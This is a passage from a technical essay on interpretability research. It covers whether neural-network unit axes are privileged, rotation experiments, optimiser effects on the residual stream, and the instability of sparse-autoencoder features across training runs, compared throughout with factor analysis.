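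The weights after a ReLU generally can't undo a rotation applied before it. Researchers can still record the activations and describe them on rotated axes, because they can always reverse the rotation before passing the activations on. Most of the experiments below use rotations of this kind, which change only the description.

### Units against random directions

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues tested whether single units in image-recognition networks are easier to interpret than random weighted sums of units. For each unit and each sum, they collected the images that activated it most and looked for a common theme. The themes seemed equally clear, and they concluded that "there is no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". But they judged the themes by eye, and Armstrong and Soelberg had shown in 1968 how easily people find a theme in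 random numbers.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a count. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and in most of them the labels apply to individual pixels. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the whole image and gives an activation for every location. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

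1. Find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation is above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked regions share with the labelled regions by the area that either of them covers.
4. If the largest of these ratios is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

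The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Human raters found 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5) interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written.

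Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 activations of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, using a rotation drawn at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space. They then counted the different concepts that had at least one detector, and found that the count had fallen by 80%. Partial rotations lowered it by smaller amounts. A network that reversed the rotation before the next layer would classify every image exactly as before, so they concluded that a layer can be equally useful with or without interpretable units.

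This result contradicted Szegedy's group, at least for networks of this kind, but it compares the units only with typical directions. A random direction in 256 dimensions has a weight of about 1/16 on each unit, so it mixes nearly all of them and is almost at right angles to each. An 80% drop shows that the units are much better axes than these mixtures, but not whether some other set of axes would be better still.

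Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored how interpretable a direction is by how similar its five most activating images look. They measured similarity with another image model, which agreed moderately well with human judgements for the early layers of a network. In an early layer of 256 units, they grouped the activation patterns into clusters and used the direction of each cluster's centre as an axis. These directions scored higher than the single units and the axes from principal components and ICA. The cluster directions need not be at right angles, so a rotation of the units could not, in general, produce all of them. In the 1930s, Thurstone had likewise drawn axes through clusters of tests and then dropped the requirement that the axes be at right angles.

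### Removing the nonlinearity

If ReLU makes the unit axes special, removing it should eliminate the effect of rotation. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the Network Dissection experiment on three image classifiers. The first was a standard ResNet-50, a network built from blocks that each add their output to a running total, with a ReLU after each addition. The second was the same network trained without those ReLUs. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no nonlinear function after the additions.

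In the standard network, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew, as it had in AlexNet. In the modified ResNet-50 the number did not fall, and in ConvNeXt it rose. These results fit the theory, but both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the standard one before any rotation, so they had fewer to lose. Removing a ReLU also changes what a network learns, and the experiment can't separate that change from the effect of the removal on the axes.

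A different test rotates the values before the ReLU, where in theory later weights can't undo the rotation. Godfrey and colleagues took a small network for classifying photographs, changed the axes of one layer, froze everything up to that layer, and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell slightly when they reordered and rescaled the units, and much more when they applied a random rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the layers one at a time in a network with 92% accuracy, freezing each rotated layer and retraining the later ones. Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy, and the loss grew with depth. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

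That is strong evidence that the bases of such a layer are not all equivalent. It doesn't show that the trained axes were the only good ones, because a random rotation would probably make any carefully chosen set of axes worse.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method (2025)* presents a test of whether activations cluster around the axes along which the nonlinear function acts. These axes can differ from the units, since a designer can choose a function that acts along other directions. The paper argues that when they do, the function's axes predict the alignment of the activations better than the units do. If so, the units are special only because designers usually apply ReLU and similar functions to one unit at a time.

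### Do separately trained networks agree on their axes?

Psychologists split their samples to test whether a factor would reappear. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by training it twice from different random starting weights. If the task and the architecture determine the axes, the units of the two networks should match, apart from their order and scale.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching networks together, feeding the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another. At the join, they allowed only a reordering and positive rescaling of the units. The original networks had an accuracy of 91.3%, and the stitched ones lost less than 10 percentage points at every layer but one. When they allowed any linear map, the stitched networks lost almost no accuracy. The two networks had therefore learned nearly the same space, but their unit axes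 agreed only in part.

To measure agreement unit by unit, Brown and colleagues paired the units of two networks one to one so as to maximize the pairs' total covariance, and averaged the result over the layers. A value near 1 would have meant that the networks were copies of each other with their units reordered. The value stayed well below 1, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. Two untrained networks with random weights matched better than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. This suggests that training does not lead networks to a common set of axes.

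Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion the same year. They needed a score for comparing networks of different sizes, whose units cannot be paired one to one. Their method gives every unit in a network an equal share of weight, which can be split among several units in the other network but must be used in full. Simply matching each unit to its best partner can mislead. Suppose network Z contains all the units of X and all the units of Y, and the units of X do not correlate with those of Y. Best-partner matching gives both X and Y a perfect score with Z, although X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5.

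Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network's activations and recomputed the score, which was highest on the unit axes and fell steadily as the rotation grew. This happened in early and late layers, for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images.

The two studies used different baselines, so both can be right. Khosla and Williams compared the unit axes with random axes in the same trained networks and found that the unit axes agree more across networks. Brown and colleagues compared trained with untrained networks and found that training lowers the agreement. Untrained units may match well because many respond to crude properties of an image, such as its brightness, which would make it easy to find a similar unit in another network. The agreement between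 trained networks is above chance but far from the near-identity that would justify calling the axes universal.

The units of two networks can also match for a trivial reason. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, the units of the later layers matched much better. In these networks, each block adds to a running total, so later layers could inherit axes from the shared blocks. Two networks trained from a common starting point may therefore share axes because of that starting point, just as two of Swift's shipments of boxes would give the same factors because the same rules produced both.

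*Contravariance Theory (2026)* offers an explanation for the nontrivial part of the agreement, arguing that the constraints of a task can produce privileged axes. The informal idea is that a hard task has few good solutions, so different networks that solve it end up alike, even at the level of single units. The argument for single units relies on a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, which makes the next case difficult for it.

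### The residual stream and the optimiser

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Only a normalization step acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time, and this effect is small. Rotating the stream and adjusting every reading and writing matrix to match would therefore leave the model's outputs nearly unchanged, so in theory the coordinates should have no special meaning.

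The prediction was wrong. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and his colleagues reported that a few coordinates of the stream take unusually large values. In 2023 Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah, at the AI company Anthropic, examined this effect by measuring the kurtosis of the coordinates. A coordinate that mixes many unrelated directions should have roughly Gaussian values, and so a kurtosis near 3. The kurtosis they measured was much higher, which meant that the coordinates were not interchangeable with random directions.

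They ruled out the normalization step and rounding errors as causes, and provisionally blamed Adam, the method most researchers use to train transformers. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights move at similar rates even when their gradients differ greatly in size.

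Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the step size and the minus sign of descent, Adam's first step is (1, 1), because Adam divides each entry by its own size. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41) and Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) on the original axes. Gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

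Elhage and his colleagues trained a transformer in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own fixed random rotation, so the layers shared no coordinates for Adam to favour. The special coordinates disappeared from the stream, and the model learned about as well as an ordinary one.

*From Attention to Activation (2024)* reports a simpler version of the test. Its method, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step on the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. The hidden states of models trained this way had a kurtosis close to 3, and the models performed no worse. This considerably strengthens the evidence that Adam causes high kurtosis, because only the optimiser changed.

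Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, which seems to conflict with the OrthoAdam result. But they also found structured rotations that preserved or even improved Adam's performance. Perhaps OrthoAdam did no harm because it multiplies each gradient matrix from one side only, which mixes the weights in a limited way.

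If Adam is the cause, the residual stream has special axes that have little to do with meaning. Thurstone hoped that axes which stood out in the data would turn out to be abilities. But a coordinate of the residual stream can stand out because Adam scales each weight's update separately, much as an incidental factor in a battery of tests can come from the way an examiner ran the session.

Researchers have since tested whether these coordinates carry meaning anyway. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. They ran 627 sentences through each model and matched each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another. They measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching, then repeated the procedure after a random rotation. The average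 correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 on random ones. It was higher on the models' own axes in all 12 comparisons, but the difference is small, about 7% versus 6% of the variance.

This is the best-partner matching that Khosla and Williams criticized for inflating the scores of wide networks. The criticism matters less here, since a rotated model is as wide as the original.

De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the second model with brain scans of people reading the sentences. The correlations on the models' own axes were only 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, and rotation lowered them to 0.054 and 0.052. Rotation also lowered the correlations with linguistic properties, such as grammatical correctness, the pleasantness of a word, or how strongly its meaning involves the senses, by 0.018 to 0.054. When the researchers predicted each property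 from all the units together, the weights were concentrated on fewer units on the original axes than on random ones, which is a mild form of simple structure.

They then searched for the rotation that gave the best match and checked it on new data. The rotated axes matched the linguistic properties and the other models much better than the models' own axes did, and the brain scans somewhat better. They call the models' own axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

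The timing of the effect supports the view that training produces it. In pairs of models that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of the training data, the gap between original and rotated axes was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.014 by the end, mostly late in training. De Varda and colleagues consider Adam a possible cause. Adam also updates the weights that connect the ordinary hidden units, which do have a nonlinear function, to the stream. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few of those units could take on their meaning, so the optimiser and the nonlinearity may both contribute. The researchers did not test this explanation.

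### Rotation methods borrowed from factor analysis

Other researchers used the psychologists' tools to look for better axes, without asking whether the units are special. In 2017 Sungjoon Park, JinYeong Bak and Alice Oh applied rotation criteria from factor analysis to two common kinds of word embeddings. The rotated dimensions were easier to interpret, and the rotated vectors did as well as the originals on standard language tasks.

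An orthogonal rotation could hardly have harmed the word vectors, because it leaves every distance and scalar product between them unchanged. For the same reason, the performance of the rotated vectors doesn't show whether the new axes are right. The vectors did become easier to interpret, as expected from a rotation to simple structure, but Reyburn and Taylor's objection applies here too, since a different vocabulary might have favoured different axes.

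In 2023 Hiroaki Yamagiwa, Momose Oyama and Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied independent component analysis (ICA) to embeddings. Many of the axes had a recognizable meaning, and a typical word had large values on only a few of them. They found similar axes in embeddings for several languages, in embeddings from different training methods, and in embeddings of images.

The recurrence of these axes across languages is better evidence than a split sample, because the texts in different languages were different data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But people write about many of the same things in every language, so the axes may recur because of the subjects of the texts and the kind of axes ICA tends to find. The recurrence also does not show that any model computes with these axes.

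### Testing CLIP embeddings for a preferred direction

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked whether CLIP's embeddings had any structure that a rotation could reveal. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. One of the four researchers, Karl Rohe, had proved with Muzhe Zeng that varimax can recover true factors under certain conditions.

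If a cloud of embeddings looks the same from every direction, varimax will still return axes, but they will mean nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore took roundness as the null hypothesis, the assumption that the data have to contradict. Their test runs as follows:

1. Compute the main components of the embeddings, scaled to equal variance, so that each image has a row of k scores. Drop the first component, which mostly reflects the average image.
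2. Compute a statistic from the table of scores. One choice is the average distance of the columns' kurtosis from the Gaussian value. The other is the highest varimax score that any rotation can reach.
3. Turn each image's row by its own random rotation, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the proportion of these artificial tables whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

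Rotating each row separately scatters the images in all directions, which destroys any preferred direction but keeps each image's distance from the centre. Rotating all the rows together would turn the whole cloud without changing its shape, so the highest varimax score would stay the same. Keeping the distances matters because a perfectly round cloud with a few very distant images has a kurtosis above 3 along every axis. A test that only compared the kurtosis with 3 would wrongly count those images as evidence of special axes. Comparing with the artificial tables avoids this error because they contain points at the same distances.

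The method resembles Horn's parallel analysis, which researchers use to decide how many factors to keep, but Zhao and colleagues use it to decide whether the axes are worth choosing.

For ImageNet photographs, both statistics lay far outside the range of the artificial tables, and plots of the rotated scores showed the radial streaks that Thurstone looked for. The test found no preferred direction in two controls that used noise. When the researchers fed CLIP 10,000 images of random pixels, the p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax. When they replaced the embeddings themselves with random numbers, the values were 0.55 and 0.60.

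These four p-values are consistent with a sound test, but measuring its false-positive rate would take many runs, because a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when there is no preferred direction. With the images of random pixels, the p-values rose as the researchers kept more components, so the test's result depends partly on k. It is also unclear which version of CLIP produced the main result, because the larger one is listed in the main text and the smaller one in the appendix.

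Showing that a cloud of points isn't round is not enough to justify varimax. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a cloud with a preferred direction, in which the points form two Gaussian clusters, one standard deviation to either side of the centre. Given enough data, the test would detect that this cloud isn't round. But the kurtosis along the line between the clusters is only 2.5, so if the other factor is Gaussian, varimax would choose the wrong axes, as in Wang's counterexample. Like Rohe and Zeng, Zhao and colleagues have to assume that every factor has a kurtosis above 3.

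They next used varimax to break each embedding into a weighted sum of 50 directions at right angles, which they call concepts. They label a concept by the images that score highest on it. Because CLIP places text in the same space, they can also find the written descriptions that score highest. In one example, which they picked by hand, the top images all show butterflies feeding on flowers, while those for the corresponding unrotated component mix furniture with animals. For a second concept, drawn at random from the 50, the top images show screws with rotation and a mixture of screws and knitwear without it.

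The most informative experiment changes the embeddings and measures the effect. The Waterbirds data set contains photographs of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. CLIP classifies a bird by checking whether the embedding of its photograph is closer to that of "a landbird" or "a waterbird". It does badly when a land bird appears against water or a water bird against land, so researchers report the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background as well as the average.

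Zhao and colleagues looked for concepts whose best descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They set the scores on those concepts to zero, rebuilt the embeddings, and ran the classification again. They also tried two other data sets. In iWildCam, the model must name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the camera's location can mislead it. In CelebA, the model must recognize hair colour, and the misleading clue is glasses. All figures in the table are percentages.

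| Data set and measure | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Rebuilt without the misleading concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1 | 39.0 | 60.7 |
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.2 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| CelebA, average | 81.2 | 78.1 | 82.6 |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 22.6 percentage points, more than half its original value. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 22.6% increase. The gain came from removing the background concepts, since rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts had little effect. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by less than one point, mostly because of the rebuilding.

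An intervention of this kind is better evidence than a list of similar images, for the same reason that Gray's drugs were better evidence than a questionnaire. Zeroing some directions changed the classifier's mistakes about backgrounds but left it able to recognize birds. However, Zhao and colleagues did not remove the same number of background directions from the unrotated components or from another rotation, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on varimax's choice of axes. They also knew in advance which clue was misleading in each data set and used that knowledge to design the search.

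Like every rotation, the method can also represent only as many concepts as it has axes at right angles, so fifty axes can represent fifty concepts. The smaller CLIP model, with 512 dimensions, has room for at most 512 axes, but the world's photographs surely contain more concepts than that.

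## 2023–2026: sparse autoencoders and features that change between training runs

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it does not give each concept a dimension of its own. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space of several hundred dimensions has a vast number of directions that are nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. A network can therefore give each of thousands of concepts its own direction. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, reading off one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present. This interference stays small if few concepts are present at once, and most concepts, such as baseball or Latin grammar,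 are absent from most sentences. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in very small networks. If large networks use it too, no rotation of the units can separate their concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for more directions than there are dimensions. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately a team at Anthropic, trained SAEs on the activations of language models, and in 2024 OpenAI did the same for its model GPT-4 and the Anthropic team for Claude 3 Sonnet. Let h be the column of activations for one token (a word or a piece of one). The encoder, the first half of the SAE, gives each feature a strength:

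z = ReLU(Vh + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, z holds the features' strengths, and b is a constant close to the average activation. Training adjusts V, W, b and c to make this loss as small as possible over many tokens:

∑ᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)² + α ∑ⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by α. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero because of the corner in ReLU. The columns of W must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match.

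The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. If a feature's true strength is s and it acts alone, the loss (s − z)² + αz is smallest when the estimate z is s − α/2. Later SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for each feature. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has 16,384 features and uses 64 of them per token.

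### Sparse scores instead of sparse loadings

The equation ĥ = Wz + b has the same form as the factor model, and most of its parts have a counterpart there.

| Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Person | Token in its context |
| Test score | Activation of a hidden unit |
| Factor | Feature |
| Loadings Λ | Decoder directions W |
| Factor scores f | Strengths z, never negative |
| Estimated scores f̂ | Output of the encoder |
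| Remainder ε, uncorrelated between tests | Reconstruction error, with no such assumption |
| Fewer factors than tests | Many more features than units |
| Simple structure: many loadings near zero | Sparsity: most strengths exactly zero |

The last row shows the most important difference. Thurstone assumed that each test draws on few abilities, while SAEs are trained on the assumption that each token involves few concepts. The SAE loss does not favour zeros in W, and a feature's direction usually involves hundreds of units. This is reasonable in the residual stream, where individual units have little meaning. SAEs are therefore closer to Rohe and Zeng's conditions, which concern scores, than to Thurstone's. Sparse scores are also more plausible for sentences than they were for people's abilities.

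Having more features than dimensions changes what remains undetermined. In factor analysis, the factors span a small part of the space of tests, so finding that part is informative. The 16,384 directions of a GPT-2 SAE normally span all 768 dimensions, so their span carries no information. Rotating the 16,384 strengths by any Q still leaves the product unchanged, since (WQ)(Qᵀz) = Wz, but for nearly every Q, Qᵀz would have negative entries and hardly any zeros. Sparsity therefore rules out nearly every rotation.

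Even if W is known, h = Wz gives 768 equations for 16,384 unknown strengths, so infinitely many solutions exist. Guttman similarly found that fixed loadings don't determine the factor scores, although the cause there was the unobserved remainder. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from the older literature on sparse coding to show when sparsity is enough to give a unique answer. A set of directions meets the "spark condition" if no two different columns of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activations. If two SAEs both meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied collection of activations, using at most k features for each activation, their directions must be the same apart from order and scale.

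The theorem shows that feature directions need not be arbitrary even when they outnumber the dimensions, but its conditions are far from practice. It assumes a collection of activations whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the full set. That is 940,800 activations for 16 features and k = 3, and a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 features and k = 64. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs never achieve.

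### Eight moods in a plane

The spark condition fails whenever three features lie in one plane and k is at least 2, because one of the three directions is then a weighted sum of the other two. The eight moods that Russell's circle spaces evenly around a plane show what can happen. Suppose that a network gives each mood its own direction in that plane and that each input expresses one mood with strength 1. An SAE has four features to spend on the plane. Strengths can't be negative, so happy and sad need separate features. Two training runs might give these results:

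| Mood | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 × happy | 0.71 × excited + 0.71 × calm |
| Excited | 0.71 × happy + 0.71 × astonished | 1 × excited |
| Astonished | 1 × astonished | 0.71 × excited + 0.71 × nervous |
| Nervous | 0.71 × astonished + 0.71 × sad | 1 × nervous |

The other four moods follow the same pattern, with "still" as the last feature in the first run and "sluggish" as the last in the second. Both runs rebuild every mood perfectly, use 1.5 features on average and have an average total strength of 1.21, so neither the penalty nor the TopK rule can distinguish between them. A TopK SAE with k = 2 could turn the four directions by any angle and still rebuild every mood. The penalty does exclude the angles between the two runs' solutions, because the average total strength there is higher, reaching 1.31.

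Sparsity doesn't favor either run's features because the plane holds more moods than the SAE has features for, and the moods surround the origin evenly. If the inputs expressed only happy, astonished, sad or still, sparsity would favor the first run, where the total strength would be 1, compared with 1.41 in the second. A researcher who looked only at the first run would report that the network has a feature for happiness and builds excitement from it, while one who looked only at the second would report the reverse.

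### Training the same SAE twice

SAE training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local optima, as rotation criteria did in Browne's trials with the box data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

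Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine between directions, which for decoder directions is the same as the congruence coefficient. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they paired features by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared. The threshold is far above chance, since the best of 32,768 random partners in 768 dimensions would reach about 0.15. But it is lenient by psychologists' standards, since two directions 45 degrees apart, like "happy" and "excited" in the plane of moods, just meet it.

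With seven more seeds, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30% of them. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or k, the number of features active on each input, and rose when they trained for longer. Features that fired often were more likely to be shared. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

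Some of the features without a partner were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. One feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it, so anyone who trained only that second SAE would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

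Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They propose that researchers routinely report the average similarity after the best pairing:

(1/n) × max ∑ |aᵢ · bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over the n pairs, aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder directions from two SAEs, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. They first tried it on artificial data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU SAEs with a penalty. The agreement between runs rose and fell with the agreement with the truth, which a researcher can't measure on a real network. For a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, agreement between runs reached 0.80. Similarity grew with how often a feature was active, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

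The two sets of findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An average cosine similarity of 0.80 can still leave a sizeable minority of features without a match, and about 17% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity below 0.58. They also used half as many features, worked on the residual stream, and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is close to the best case. The studies do disagree about how ReLU and TopK SAEs compare. Song and colleagues found that many features of their ReLU SAEs were almost never active and lowered the average, which may explain part of the difference.

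### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features recur across training runs, which a single average can't show. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. All 96 used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They did not require one-to-one pairs, but pairing features that way with the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same matches.

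On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, which here means four runs or fewer.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 52% | 10% |
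| Share of tokens on which a feature is active, on average | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Dimensions that the directions effectively fill, out of 768 | about 620 | about 450 to 500 |

A second table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the first row in the same setting. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the counts include only those that predicted the feature's activity well. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran". Typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns, or to "no longer" and similar phrases. Given 100 labelled descriptions as examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the right group 88% of the time.

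Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the effect of setting some features' strengths to zero. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four for every stable one. This more than made up for the difference, since four average unstable features are together active on 0.72% of tokens and one stable feature on 0.44%. Removing the unstable features barely changed the share of variance that the SAE explained, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it much more. The pattern was the same when they fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

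Most of what an SAE contributes to reconstruction therefore survives a change of seed, but some individual features do not. Rare features are the most likely to be unstable, which is a problem for a researcher searching for one rare concept. Song and colleagues list better consistency for rare but potentially critical features as an open problem.

More data helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction but strictly matched only 2% of its features, and those trained on 50 million matched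 29%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow, provided that the best possible SAE is unique apart from the order of its features. That condition fails in the plane of moods, and more data can't fix this, just as Anderson and Rubin couldn't have identified the right rotation from a bigger sample.

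### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues' most interesting result for the old problem is that unstable features fill the same region of the activation space in every run, though individual unstable features almost never recur. The researchers computed the main directions of one SAE's unstable features, as in principal components analysis. These accounted for nearly as much of the variance among another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell unstable features from the rest by direction alone. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.67 to 0.73, and it did almost as well on SAEs it had not been trained on. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.

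One experiment tested whether directions that share a region could cause features to change between training runs. It used artificial activations in 32 dimensions, each the sum of eight directions chosen at random from 100 known ones. Eighty of the 100 were spread through the whole space, and twenty lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The features for the other twenty reappeared in only about 25% of runs and matched the true directions poorly, although together they reproduced the plane better than chance.

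This closely resembles a factor space whose axes can be rotated freely. Different training runs find the same region but different directions within it, much as Eysenck and Gray agreed on the plane of extraversion and neuroticism but not on where to place its axes. A researcher can therefore trust a claim that GPT-2 uses this region for something but have no reason to trust the label on any one feature there.

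Unlike rotations in factor analysis, which all fit exactly as well, different SAEs only reach similar losses. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their model shows one possible mechanism and does not prove that it accounts for every unstable feature. Even in the artificial data, the runs can't differ only by a rotation within the plane. If twenty directions were spread around a plane, almost all would have a neighbour within 45 degrees and count as matched. A rate of 25% suggests that the learned features also leaned out of the plane and mixed in some of the other eighty directions. In GPT-2, a random 500-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space would already contain about 65% of the variance of anything in that space, so part of the agreement between runs is unsurprising. The transfer of the main directions and the classifier is stronger evidence.

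Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that several sets of directions might be equally valid because some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and a network may store them as curved shapes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. Moving the activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to that of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

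An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. It can use the same small group of features for every point, with their strengths acting as coordinates, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Or it can tile the shape, so that each feature covers one stretch of it, such as one or two days. As in the mood example, but on a larger scale, nothing determines which axes a capturing group should use or where the boundaries between tiles should fall, so different starting weights can give different but equally good results.

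Five types of SAE trained on Llama's activations learned neither solution in pure form. They needed many more features to rebuild a shape than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that depended on the last digit, and so recurred every ten years, and others that depended on the decade. In artificial data, SAEs captured the shapes best when k was close to the true number of active shapes. A smaller k broke the shapes into pieces, and a larger k spread each one over many redundant features.

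This explains instability for concepts such as days and colours, but Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features mostly responded to fragments of spelling. The explanation applies to those features only if spelling also has several dimensions. That is plausible, since words can resemble one another in many overlapping ways, but neither group tested it.

### How many features to extract

Features split as an SAE grows, much as Rohe and Zeng's factor for statistics journals split when they extracted more factors. A feature for one kind of text in a small SAE may become three narrower features in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any SAE size gives the right list of features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

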